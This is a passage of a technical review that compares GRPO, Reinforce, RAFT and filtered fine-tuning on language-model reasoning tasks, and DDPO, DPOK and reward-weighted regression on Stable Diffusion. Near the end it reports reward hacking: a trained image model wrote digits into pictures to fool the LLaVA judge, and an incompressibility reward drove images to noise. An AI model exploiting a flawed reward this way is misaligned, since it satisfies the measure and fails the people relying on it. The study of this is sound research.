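Xiong and colleagues tested the differences between GRPO and Reinforce separately on LLaMA. Their version of Reinforce gives each answer a reward of +1 or −1 with no baseline, so when all four answers to a prompt are wrong, the update lowers the probability of each without providing a correct answer to learn from. GRPO makes no update from such a prompt.

Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong gave the largest gain in reward. Removing those whose answers were all correct did little, but removing both kinds kept entropy more stable and raised the reward slightly further. Also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to the exclusion of these prompts, not to normalization. *Reinforce-Rej*, their version that removes both kinds, matched GRPO's accuracy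 while staying closer to the base model.

One variant in the ablation fits this explanation poorly. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which also gives an all-wrong prompt a signal of zero, yet it increased the KL divergence and did not improve the reward. As described, it differs from GRPO only in not dividing by the standard deviation. The ablation is good evidence that all-wrong prompts harm Reinforce with rewards of +1 and −1, but weaker evidence that normalization is unimportant in GRPO.

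### Retests on other models

Two studies compared RAFT and GRPO on other models. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both as baselines for a new method and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems and tested them on five English-language benchmarks. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, which is comparable only within a study.

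| Study | Model | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16 | 24 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | 48 | 50 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 59 | 64 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 9 | 26 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 36 | 37 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 19 | 20 |

GRPO came out ahead overall every time, though on the 7B model each method won three of the six benchmarks. Both studies trained the 1.5B model but found very different gaps between the methods. Carrino and colleagues used grade-school problems, 61% of which the model could already solve in testing. Shi and colleagues used a much harder training set and attribute RAFT's weak results with this model to a shortage of successful samples. The contrast between the two studies supports that explanation.

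With the 0.5B model, however, RAFT lowered the score from 20% to 9%. The model's answers shrank to almost nothing within the first 20 training steps, and a version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers collapsed in the same way. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable. But their RAFT kept the highest-scoring of eight answers to every prompt, and they gave 0.1 points for correct formatting, so when all eight answers were wrong, it could train on a wrong answer in the right format. Keeping only correct answers might have prevented some of the decline.

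Carrino and colleagues also removed the probability ratios and the clipping from GRPO's loss function, which did not hurt performance. The simpler version averaged 26.5%, 38.3% and 20.2% on the three models, compared with 25.6%, 37.3% and 20.1% for GRPO. It scored higher in 17 of 27 individual comparisons, which could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict the finding that RAFT++ needs clipping, because the simpler version has no ratios that could grow without limit when a trainer reuses a batch.

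Removing the baseline as well made training unstable, and the 1.5B model ended below its starting accuracy. They take this as evidence for estimating advantages. It can also be evidence about the role of wrong answers, because the raw rewards in their setup are never negative. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1, so Reinforce without a baseline is nearly the same as filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. The version of Reinforce that Xiong and colleagues tested penalizes every wrong answer, so the two studies use the same name for methods with opposite weaknesses.

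### How much weight wrong answers should get

Shi and colleagues describe the opposite danger, which arises when most answers in a group are wrong. Training then mostly removes probability from the tokens in those answers, and with too few correct answers to concentrate it, that probability spreads over the whole vocabulary. They call this "entropy collapse" too, although here the entropy rises. Their method triples the weight of correct answers, and removing this extra weight lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy from 72% to 69%.

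Tang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, they got the best validation results by giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling one weight had much the same effect as halving the other. The two recommendations are compatible if the best ratio depends on how often the model succeeds, though neither study tested this. A weak model on hard problems needs more weight on its few correct answers, while a strong model risks becoming too certain if its correct answers are weighted heavily.

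GRPO's usual weights do not prevent entropy from falling. In *ReCo* (2026), the entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 0.041 by the end of GRPO training. A reweighted version kept it at 0.164, with a similar KL divergence from the base model.

Outside mathematics, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, trained agents to carry out tasks on real websites. Their version of GRPO completed 45.4% of test tasks, compared with 39.3% for RAFT++. They suggest that RAFT++, which learns only from successes, gets too few of them on harder tasks to suppress common mistakes. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so dividing each attempt's loss by its number of steps made the push against failures about 2.4 times weaker. Using a constant divisor instead shortened the attempts but left the success rate unchanged. GRPO and RAFT++ also differed in this divisor,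 and each result comes from a single run, so the gap between their success rates does not isolate the value of learning from failures.

Supervised methods can also learn from wrong answers. *NFT* (2025) adds wrong answers to a supervised loss and reaches results comparable to GRPO's. It also proves that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses fresh samples. In practice, the choice between using and discarding wrong answers therefore matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

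Wrong answers can be the more reliable part of the data, because some verifiers can show that an answer is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. For example, a program can pass every available test and still have a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from confident rejections in such cases. The paper states the same limitation that Shi and colleagues describe, which is that a penalty does not determine where the removed probability should go.

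In all these comparisons, RAFT kept drawing new samples from the policy as it improved. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) instead filtered samples from the base model only once, and GRPO beat this method by 8 to 11 points on a counting task.

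## One-time filtering and GRPO on counting problems

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, so in effect it trains only on prompts that the current policy solves some of the time. This selection of prompts, rather than the update rule, might explain why GRPO outperforms filtering. If so, filtered fine-tuning should match GRPO when it trains on the same prompts. Chaudhry tested this by training the same model with each method, using the same prompts and verifier.

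### The task and the design

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) built a generator of counting problems to study how GRPO behaves with little training data. Each problem gives a range of integers and several steps for filtering and transforming them. The answer is a single number, which a program computes exactly. In one of Chaudhry's hard test problems, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, and then keep those divisible by 8. It must then square each remaining number, reverse the digits of each square, and report the median, using the lower of the two middle values if the count is even.

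The filters leave 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. Reversing the digits of their squares gives 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. A mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The base model's own success in eight attempts determined each problem's difficulty: at least six correct answers made it easy, and at most one made it hard. There were three sets of training prompts:

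- The easy set had 100 easy problems.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- The curated set had the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts.

Filtering sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model in a single round, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates, and fine-tuned on the rest for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. Both methods used 19,200 rollouts on the easy and mixed sets, but filtering used only 14,016 on the curated set.

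Chaudhry gave filtering 27 tuning runs, covering three learning rates and three numbers of passes for each prompt set. GRPO had no tuning runs and used Bauer and colleagues' recipe almost unchanged. This difference in tuning favours filtering, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain any GRPO lead. Chaudhry ran each final configuration with three random seeds.

Before any training, Chaudhry registered predictions and a rule for which differences would count. A difference had to exceed twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds on 300 test problems, and it had to have the same sign on 200 problems with longer ranges and more steps. The central prediction was that curated prompts would let filtering recover most of GRPO's lead.

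### GRPO led on every prompt set

The table gives results on the 300 test problems, in percent. For greedy accuracy, the model always writes its most probable next token. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight random answers at a temperature of 1. The last column gives the share of greedy answers that hit the 4,352-token limit and scored zero.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Hit the limit |
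|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3 | 42.5 | 4.3 |
| Filtering, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 2.4 |
| Filtering, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 2.0 |
| Filtering, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 3.1 |
| Filtering in three rounds, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 1.6 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 3.0 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 8.7 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 7.6 |
| GRPO, mixed, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 1.0 |
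| GRPO, mixed, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 4.7 |

GRPO's greedy accuracy was higher than one-time filtering's by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed prompts and 10.9 on the curated prompts. Only the curated comparison was registered. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, along with the three-round version of filtering and the checks on overlong answers. The additions are useful because GRPO had more rollouts in the registered comparison. Its lead was about as large where both methods had the same number of rollouts, so the extra rollouts probably explain little of the lead.

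One-time filtering hardly changed greedy accuracy, but it raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Much of that gain may come from formatting. One control run used GRPO to reward any complete answer that stated a final result, right or wrong. Its sampled accuracy rose more than any filtered model's, but its greedy accuracy fell below the base model's. A random reward made the model worse on both measures, so GRPO's greedy gain depends on rewarding correct answers, though each control had only one seed.

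The same control gives reason for caution about claims of transfer to other tasks. On GSM8K, the three GRPO models scored 92.7% to 93.3%, compared with 88.0% for the base model. The model trained only for format scored 93.2%.

Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers than those trained with filtering and hit the token limit more often. In every GRPO run on the mixed and curated prompts, more than 5% of answers hit the limit. Under the registered protocol, a result above that level should not be used as a headline number without further checks. Chaudhry therefore rescored the test in the way least favourable to GRPO, counting every answer that hit the limit as correct for filtering and wrong for GRPO. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

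On the 200 harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, too many to draw a firm conclusion. In an exploratory test with twice the limit, GRPO on the curated prompts scored 15.0 points higher than filtering on the main test and 11.5 points higher on the harder one.

GRPO made the model more reliable at solving a problem on one attempt, but it did not enlarge the set of problems the model could ever solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% at least once and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

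### Why better prompts did not rescue filtering

Filtering on the curated prompts scored 2.7 points lower than filtering on the full mixed set, contrary to the prediction. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the result is good evidence that curation did not help but only weak evidence that it hurt accuracy. GRPO did about equally well on the two sets.

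Choosing prompts does not control how many solutions each one contributes. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but contributed only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that filtering kept. For five prompts, 192 attempts produced no correct answer.

GRPO weights prompts more evenly than filtering does. Suppose the model solves one prompt once in eight attempts and another seven times in eight. Filtering gives the easier prompt seven times as much weight. Under GRPO's formula, the single correct answer to the harder prompt gets an advantage of 2.65, while the seven correct answers to the easier one get 0.38 each, which also adds up to 2.65.

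GRPO's selection also changes during training, because prompts drop out once the policy solves them every time, whereas one-time filtering keeps training on the same easy solutions. On the mixed prompts, the share of GRPO groups with eight identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% near the end.

Curation may even have removed useful prompts. It dropped 20 hard ones because the base model had failed all eight attempts at each, but the 192 later attempts included correct answers to at least 15 of them.

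Test accuracy by difficulty fits this account. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the one-time filtered models scored 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO model trained on the mixed prompts scored 58.0%. Hard problems accounted for 85% of that GRPO model's total improvement. The base model already scored 92% on the easy problems, which left little room for improvement.

However, a shortage of hard examples cannot fully explain GRPO's lead. On the easy set, which had no hard prompts, filtering yielded 13,834 correct answers, but GRPO still led by 8.4 points. The GRPO model scored 40.7% on hard problems after training only on easy ones.

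Stale samples are another possible cause, which the three-round version of filtering partly tested. Chaudhry used 64 answers to each curated prompt in each round and sampled those for the second and third rounds from the latest policy. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%.

Even that share may not come entirely from fresher samples, because the three-round version also trained on 18% more correct answers and took 18% more update steps. The gain is also close to the variation between machines. The experiment does not separate the possible causes of the remaining 7.7 points. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared answers within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of 3, used five times the learning rate and had more rollouts.

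### What counts as a sample

Bauer and colleagues reported that training GRPO on problems of mixed difficulty was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones. They measured efficiency by the number of training problems rather than training steps, and every run took 300 steps. On their counting task, 100 mixed problems and 500 easy ones both raised accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the run on 100 easy problems became unstable and ended at 21.9%.

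Chaudhry's three-seed version gives weaker support. Mixed prompts beat easy ones by 3.7 points under filtering, which met the registered rule. The difference under GRPO was larger, at 4.4 points, but did not meet the rule because accuracy on the easy prompts varied from 70.0% to 77.7% between seeds.

Between filtering and GRPO, the budgets look very different depending on the unit. The table gives averages per run.

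| Training | Rollouts sampled | Rollouts used | Training tokens | Update steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, easy | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 |
| Filtering, mixed | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 |
| Filtering, curated | 14,016 | 6,653 | 13.4 million | 1,664 |
| Filtering in three rounds, curated | 14,016 | 7,828 | 16.7 million | 1,963 |
| GRPO, easy | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 |
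| GRPO, mixed | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 |
| GRPO, curated | 19,200 | 19,200 | 20.6 million | 300 |

On the easy prompts, GRPO reached higher accuracy than filtering with the same number of rollouts, about a quarter of the training tokens and less than a twentieth of the update steps. On the mixed prompts, it needed 45% more training tokens than filtering because it also trained on wrong answers and its answers were longer.

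Filtering took so many steps because it went over the same solutions four or eight times. More passes would probably not have closed the gap. On the mixed prompts, at the learning rate Chaudhry selected, going from four passes to eight lowered validation accuracy from 67% to 63%, though on only 100 problems.

Filtering looks better if one counts computing time, either for training alone or for the whole project. Training on the mixed prompts took 7.0 GPU-hours with filtering and 27.1 with GRPO, although the filtering figure leaves out the initial sampling. With tuning and evaluation included, the totals were nearly equal, at 31.0 GPU-hours for filtering and 32.0 for GRPO.

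A stored set of base-model answers can also be reused across many runs. All the one-time filtering runs, including tuning, shared 38,400 samples, whereas the nine main GRPO runs generated 172,800. Because the filtering runs share samples, the spread between their seeds does not include the variation from drawing the initial set. Using fewer samples is also of little benefit when greedy accuracy hardly improves.

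### Reconciling the result with the near-tie of 2025

On mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found that repeated filtering achieved 84% to 99% of GRPO's improvement over the base model. In Chaudhry's experiment, one-time filtering on the mixed prompts achieved only 20% of GRPO's improvement.

The difference in scoring does not explain this. Xiong and colleagues averaged over sampled answers, while Chaudhry mainly measured greedy accuracy. But scoring Chaudhry's models on sampled answers too increases GRPO's lead to between 17 and 25 points. Filtering on the mixed prompts then achieves 34% of GRPO's improvement, still far less than in 2025.

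Refreshing the samples is a more plausible cause. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current policy in every iteration, and by the hundredth iteration they had drawn about 102,000 prompts. Chaudhry's filtering used at most 100 prompts and sampled from one policy, or from three in the later version. The two results do not conflict, because Chaudhry never tested filtering with a refresh at every step. Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from fresher samples and how much from the far larger supply of problems.

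*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* tests the effect of refreshing samples more directly, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own short, correct answers. One version refreshed the samples at every step, and the other only once per 50 steps' worth of questions, for seven rounds. Both used the same filter, but the version with less frequent refreshes lost substantial accuracy on a set of competition problems, while the other preserved it. The training aimed to shorten the model's reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to training for accuracy.

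Rare refreshes need not hurt GRPO, however. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained five models on mathematics for 4,096 updates each, refreshing the samples 4 times instead of the usual 1,024. Their version matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. It needed two changes to do so:

- They relaxed the clipping, because the usual limits blocked much of the useful learning from stale samples and accuracy levelled off too low.
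- They skipped any wrong answer containing a token that the current policy had made extremely improbable. Without this rule, training with relaxed clipping improved at first and then collapsed.

The collapse came mainly from the tokens after the improbable one. GRPO weights each token by its own probability ratio, so it keeps making large updates to the end of an answer even when the policy would now almost never generate the beginning.

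Tian and colleagues also used each stored answer only once, whereas Chaudhry's filtering made repeated passes over a small set. Tian's result shows that few refreshes alone cannot explain a large gap. Stale answers may do more harm when a method learns only from correct answers, but none of these studies tested both methods at several refresh rates on one task. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) describes the theoretical guarantees for filtering with infrequent refreshes as limited, and raises the question of whether stale samples could even speed up convergence.

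**Learning from wrong answers** can help a lot even when every sample is fresh. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with filtering that always sampled from the current policy, on tasks including Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 53.6% when it trained only on correct answers, 65.9% when it also learned to avoid wrong ones, and 71.4% with GRPO. Learning from wrong answers therefore accounted for 12 of the 18 points between filtering and GRPO.

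The order reversed with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where training on correct answers alone reached 44.0% and GRPO reached 37.7%. On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone came within about 4 points of GRPO for both models. So the same two methods can nearly tie or differ widely, depending on the model and the task. Wrong answers plausibly also account for part of Chaudhry's remaining 7.7 points, but no run on the counting task isolated their effect.

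The ranking of these methods has also varied on other tasks. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer weather questions by running code on atmospheric data. They compared filtering alone, reinforcement learning with a relative of GRPO, and filtering followed by reinforcement learning. All three improved on the base model. Reinforcement learning alone gave the best 4-billion-parameter model, with a verifier score of 0.572, and the combination gave the best 27-billion-parameter model, with 0.708.

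Yu and colleagues' filter kept at most two successful attempts per question, which prevents easy questions from dominating the data as they did in Chaudhry's filtering. Even so, filtering alone was not the best method at either size. They ran each configuration only once, and the combination of filtering and GRPO had more training than either method alone.

*HexIt* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on a geometric task, dividing solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Expert iteration improved the policy, while PPO and GRPO made it worse from the same starting point. Each of the three iterations collected 1,024 attempts from the policy, then trained on them for up to 1,000 update steps. Both policy-gradient methods collapsed without a KL limit, and the policy still got worse with one, even though training stopped after 20 steps per iteration. The policy-gradient settings came from an earlier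 pilot and were not tuned for this comparison, so they may have suited the task poorly.

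## Reward-weighted regression and policy gradients in Stable Diffusion

In 2023, researchers compared supervised training with policy gradients on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The effect of the update rule was again hard to separate from the effect of fresh samples. The supervised method was usually reward-weighted regression (RWR), which weights each sample by its reward instead of keeping or discarding it.

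### What repeated weighting converges to

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) comes from robotics, where trying random movements on a physical machine is often infeasible. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned robot control into a regression problem in which movements with better outcomes count for more. They built on an expectation-maximization method by Dayan and Hinton, and reported smooth learning without dangerous jumps.

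A single round of RWR with weights exp(r/β) fits the policy to the KL-regularized optimum, π₀ exp(r/β)/Z. If the next round samples from the new policy and uses the same β, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k perfect rounds the policy is

πₖ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β),

which is what one round at the temperature β/k would give. The table applies this to the toy model with β = 1, where the reward model prefers C and people value only B.

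| Round | A | B | C | KL from base (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 0.13 |

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, k rounds of RWR raise the mean reward by kσ²/β and move the policy k²σ²/(2β²) nats from the base model. Repeated RWR therefore has no fixed penalty for moving away from the base model, even though each round solves a problem with a fixed penalty. Multiplying each weight by π₀/πₖ would restore the original target, but that requires likelihoods, which diffusion models don't readily provide for finished images. A cruder way to keep the policy near the base model is to mix the original training data into every round.

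Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, studied the version of reward-weighted regression that uses the rewards themselves as weights, which requires them to be positive. When each output gets a single reward, as an image does, a round of training with no sampling or fitting error raises the mean reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. They proved that the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-reward choices, provided it can represent any distribution. If the reward model is flawed, those choices may not be the best images.

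### One weighted round on human labels

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a single round of reward-weighted training. They generated about 27,500 images from some 2,700 prompts that specified a colour, a number of objects or a background, such as "two green dogs on the table". People labelled whether each image matched its prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these labels, then used its scores to weight the images in fine-tuning. To limit overfitting, they also trained on 625,000 images of the same type as the model's original training data.

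In 50% of comparisons on 120 test prompts, at least seven of nine raters thought the fine-tuned model's image matched the prompt better. Image quality fell somewhat, with oversaturated colours or duplicated objects in some pictures. Some prompts also produced less varied images. The labellers had judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt, so the weights carried little information about quality.

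The original training data greatly reduced the damage. The next table gives FID, which measures how far generated images as a group are from real photographs (lower is better), and the reward model's mean score.

| Model | FID | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Trained on human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With 16,000 unlabelled generated images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
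| With original training data added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Lee and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with selection, which drew 16 images from the base model and kept the four with the highest rewards. The fine-tuned model won a two-thirds majority for prompt match in 20% of comparisons, compared with 10% for selection. For image quality, the figures were 3% for the fine-tuned model and 20% for selection. Selection thus kept most of the improvement in prompt match without the loss of quality, but it requires generating four times as many images for every request.

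### Treating each denoising step as an action

Training a diffusion model with reward-weighted regression (RWR) involves two approximations. First, weighted likelihood training only approximately maximizes the reward subject to a limit on KL divergence. Second, the denoising loss replaces the likelihood with a bound on it, so even a perfect optimizer would not fit the weighted distribution exactly. Black, Janner and colleagues concluded in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that using RWR for diffusion models lacks a theoretical justification.

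Their method, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), avoids the bound by treating every denoising step as an action, the approach outlined earlier. From the current noisy image x_t, the network predicts a mean μ_θ for the next image, x_{t−1}, and the sampler adds noise with a fixed variance σ_t². The log-probability of the step is then

log p(x_{t−1}|x_t) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖²/(2σ_t²) + constant.

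The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. Raising the log-probability moves the predicted mean towards that noise. DDPO does this at every step of an image's path if the finished image scores above average, and does the opposite if it scores below average. Most of these changes are irrelevant to the reward, and it takes many images for them to average out.

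The policy gradient is

average over paths of r(x₀) Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t),

with rewards normalized by a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. To take several updates per batch, DDPO multiplies each term by PPO's probability ratio, applied here to denoising steps:

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1}|x_t),

where p_old is the policy that generated the path. The correction covers each step separately and ignores changes in how often the policy reaches x_t, a shortcut that PPO also takes with tokens. DDPO clips the ratio as PPO does, but with a margin of only 0.0001, compared with the 0.2 typical for PPO.

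### DDPO against RWR

Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used three rewards. The compressibility reward favored images that make small JPEG files, the incompressibility reward favored images that make large ones, and the aesthetic reward was a score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts were the names of 398 animals for the file-size rewards and 45 common animals for the aesthetic reward.

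*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* tested two versions of reward-weighted regression (RWR), both in repeated rounds of sampling and training. One weighted images by their exponentiated rewards, and the other did filtered fine-tuning, keeping the top 10% of images for each prompt and weighting them equally. Neither version used a KL penalty, and nor did DDPO, the paper's policy gradient method.

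DDPO's reward, plotted against the number of images scored, was clearly higher than that of both versions of RWR on all three tasks. The version of DDPO with the ratio ρ_t did slightly better than plain REINFORCE, probably because it made four updates per batch instead of one. For RWR, filtering did about as well as exponential weighting, which is surprising because the exponential weights differed so little between images. With the listed setting, an image got only 1.22 times the weight of one scoring one unit lower. Something other than the choice of weights may have limited both versions of RWR.

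Counting scored images makes sense when rewards take a lot of work to obtain, as human ratings do. But the count doesn't measure how much training each method does, which the following figures show for 50,000 scored images.

| | DDPO with ratios | RWR |
|---|---|---|
| Images per round | 256 | 10,000 |
| Rounds | 195 | 5 |
| Parameter updates | about 780 | 2,000 |
| Denoising steps trained on | 2.5 million | 256,000 |

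DDPO trains on all 50 steps of every image, whereas RWR trains each copy of an image at one random noise level. DDPO therefore did about ten times as much training per scored image. Both methods took about four hours, but on different hardware. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT took about a fiftieth of DDPO's computing time. The two results are compatible if DDPO improves the model more per scored image but needs far more computation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward backpropagation is even more sample-efficient.

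### Did fresher samples explain the gap?

DDPO refreshed its samples every 256 images and RWR every 10,000, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the update rule from that of the data's age. Black and colleagues acknowledged this and reran RWR with different numbers of images per round. Smaller, more frequent rounds improved performance up to a point, then worsened it. RWR didn't reach DDPO's final reward at any setting.

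This is good evidence that stale samples alone did not cause the gap, but it doesn't show that the denoising bound did. The number of updates per round stayed fixed, so smaller rounds also meant more passes over fewer images. With 1,000 images per round, for example, the filtering version would keep 100 and train on each about 500 times. Overfitting may therefore explain the decline at high refresh rates.

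DDPO also differed from RWR in pushing the model away from below-average images. RWR cannot do this because its weights are never negative. *Advantage Weighted Matching* describes a method that keeps the ordinary denoising loss but gives below-average images negative weights, which lets researchers test the two differences separately. A later section covers such a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The denoising loss has stayed in use because of its practical advantages. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that methods based on it train more stably, work with any sampler and need to store only final images and their rewards. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives both kinds of method from a single framework, so the division between them is less sharp than it was in 2023.

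Guidance also complicated repeated rounds of filtering. Stable Diffusion generates images with *guidance*, which combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it, and exaggerates the difference. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, filtering worked in the first round, but its results deteriorated quickly afterwards. They suspected that each update upset the balance between the two predictions, so that the next round trained on worse images. Training the combined prediction fixed the problem.

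### How DDPO changed and exploited the images

DDPO changed the model's images in ways that nobody had specified. Training for a higher aesthetic score shifted its output from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, and training for smaller files led it to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. These changes also appeared with prompts outside training, strongly for other animals and less so for everyday objects.

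With incompressibility as the reward, the images eventually turned into high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. The reward was accurate, since noise makes large JPEG files, but it didn't measure anything people want from a picture of an animal.

A more complex reward used LLaVA, a model that can describe images in words, and measured how well its description of each image covered the prompt. This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The base model never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would have given no useful signal, but training on many animals and activities together improved the results. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not directly favor that style. This may be because bicycling animals are more common in cartoons than in photographs, or because cartoons are easier for LLaVA to recognize.

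When the prompts asked for a number of animals, DDPO trained the model to exploit a flaw in LLaVA, which judged the images. The model wrote the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the text led LLaVA to judge that there were six. A filter would also have kept such an image, but DDPO can strengthen a slight tendency to add lettering with each batch.

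These examples don't show which method exploits rewards sooner. Black and colleagues left preventing overoptimization to future work. For every method, they manually selected the last checkpoint before visible deterioration. A developer who couldn't inspect the outputs this way would need another way to know when to stop.

### DPOK: both methods with a KL term

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar policy gradient at the same time and added a KL penalty. For images, the natural quantity to limit is the divergence between the distributions of final images, but neither distribution can be computed. They used an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. Because both models use the same variance, each term is simple:

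KL at step t = average of ‖μ_θ(x_t, t) − μ₀(x_t, t)‖²/(2σ_t²),

where μ₀ is the base model's prediction. The sum can overstate the change in the final images, because two models can take different paths to the same picture. For efficiency, Fan and colleagues also dropped the part of the gradient that accounts for how early steps affect later penalties. *Diffusion Controller* (2026) derives a policy gradient with a different penalty term and notes that DPOK's rests on such approximations.

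The supervised method in their comparison was a single round of reward-weighted training, as in Lee and colleagues' work, with its own KL term. They tried two forms of this term. One adds a constant γ to every reward, which makes the weights more equal. The other penalizes differences between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions on the base model's images. They used the second form in the main comparison because it preserved image quality better.

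Each method trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with 20,000 images. Each prompt tested a different skill: colour (a green rabbit), combining objects (a cat with a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) or location (a dog on the moon). The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human judgments. In Fan and colleagues' check, its scores matched human preferences in 86% of comparisons for colour prompts and 74% for counting, but only 65% for complex prompts.

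The policy gradient reached a higher ImageReward than the supervised model on all four prompts. It also did better on a separate aesthetic score, on which the supervised model was sometimes worse than the base model. Eight human raters preferred the policy gradient's images for both prompt match and quality. As in the experiments on counting problems, the supervised method used only samples from the base model while the policy gradient kept drawing new ones, so the update rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

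For the green rabbit, Fan and colleagues trained each method with and without a KL term. The policy gradient produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without the term. Adding it gave images with both a high reward and a high aesthetic score. In supervised training, a stronger KL term improved the pictures but lowered ImageReward, and no setting produced both good pictures and a high ImageReward score.

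A likely reason is that the two methods measure the change on different images. The supervised term compares the models only on images from the base model, so it can miss an oversaturated rabbit that the base model would almost never draw. The policy gradient's penalty applies to images from the current policy, including new kinds of failure. This result seems more favourable to KL penalties than Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts much like early stopping. However, it comes from one prompt and 50 images per model, and it does not compare models at equal KL.

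Black and colleagues later trained one DDPO model on all four prompts without a KL penalty and got higher scores than DPOK's published scores at 20,000 scored images. Their training settings were different, so this doesn't show that the penalty was unnecessary. On the wolves prompt, the aesthetic score began to drop noticeably within 25,000 images while training kept optimizing ImageReward.

DPOK also improved models trained on many prompts. With 104 prompts and 50,000 images, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score stayed almost the same, at 5.43 compared with 5.39. Fan and colleagues did not run the supervised method in that setting.

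### Filtering as a KL limit on final images

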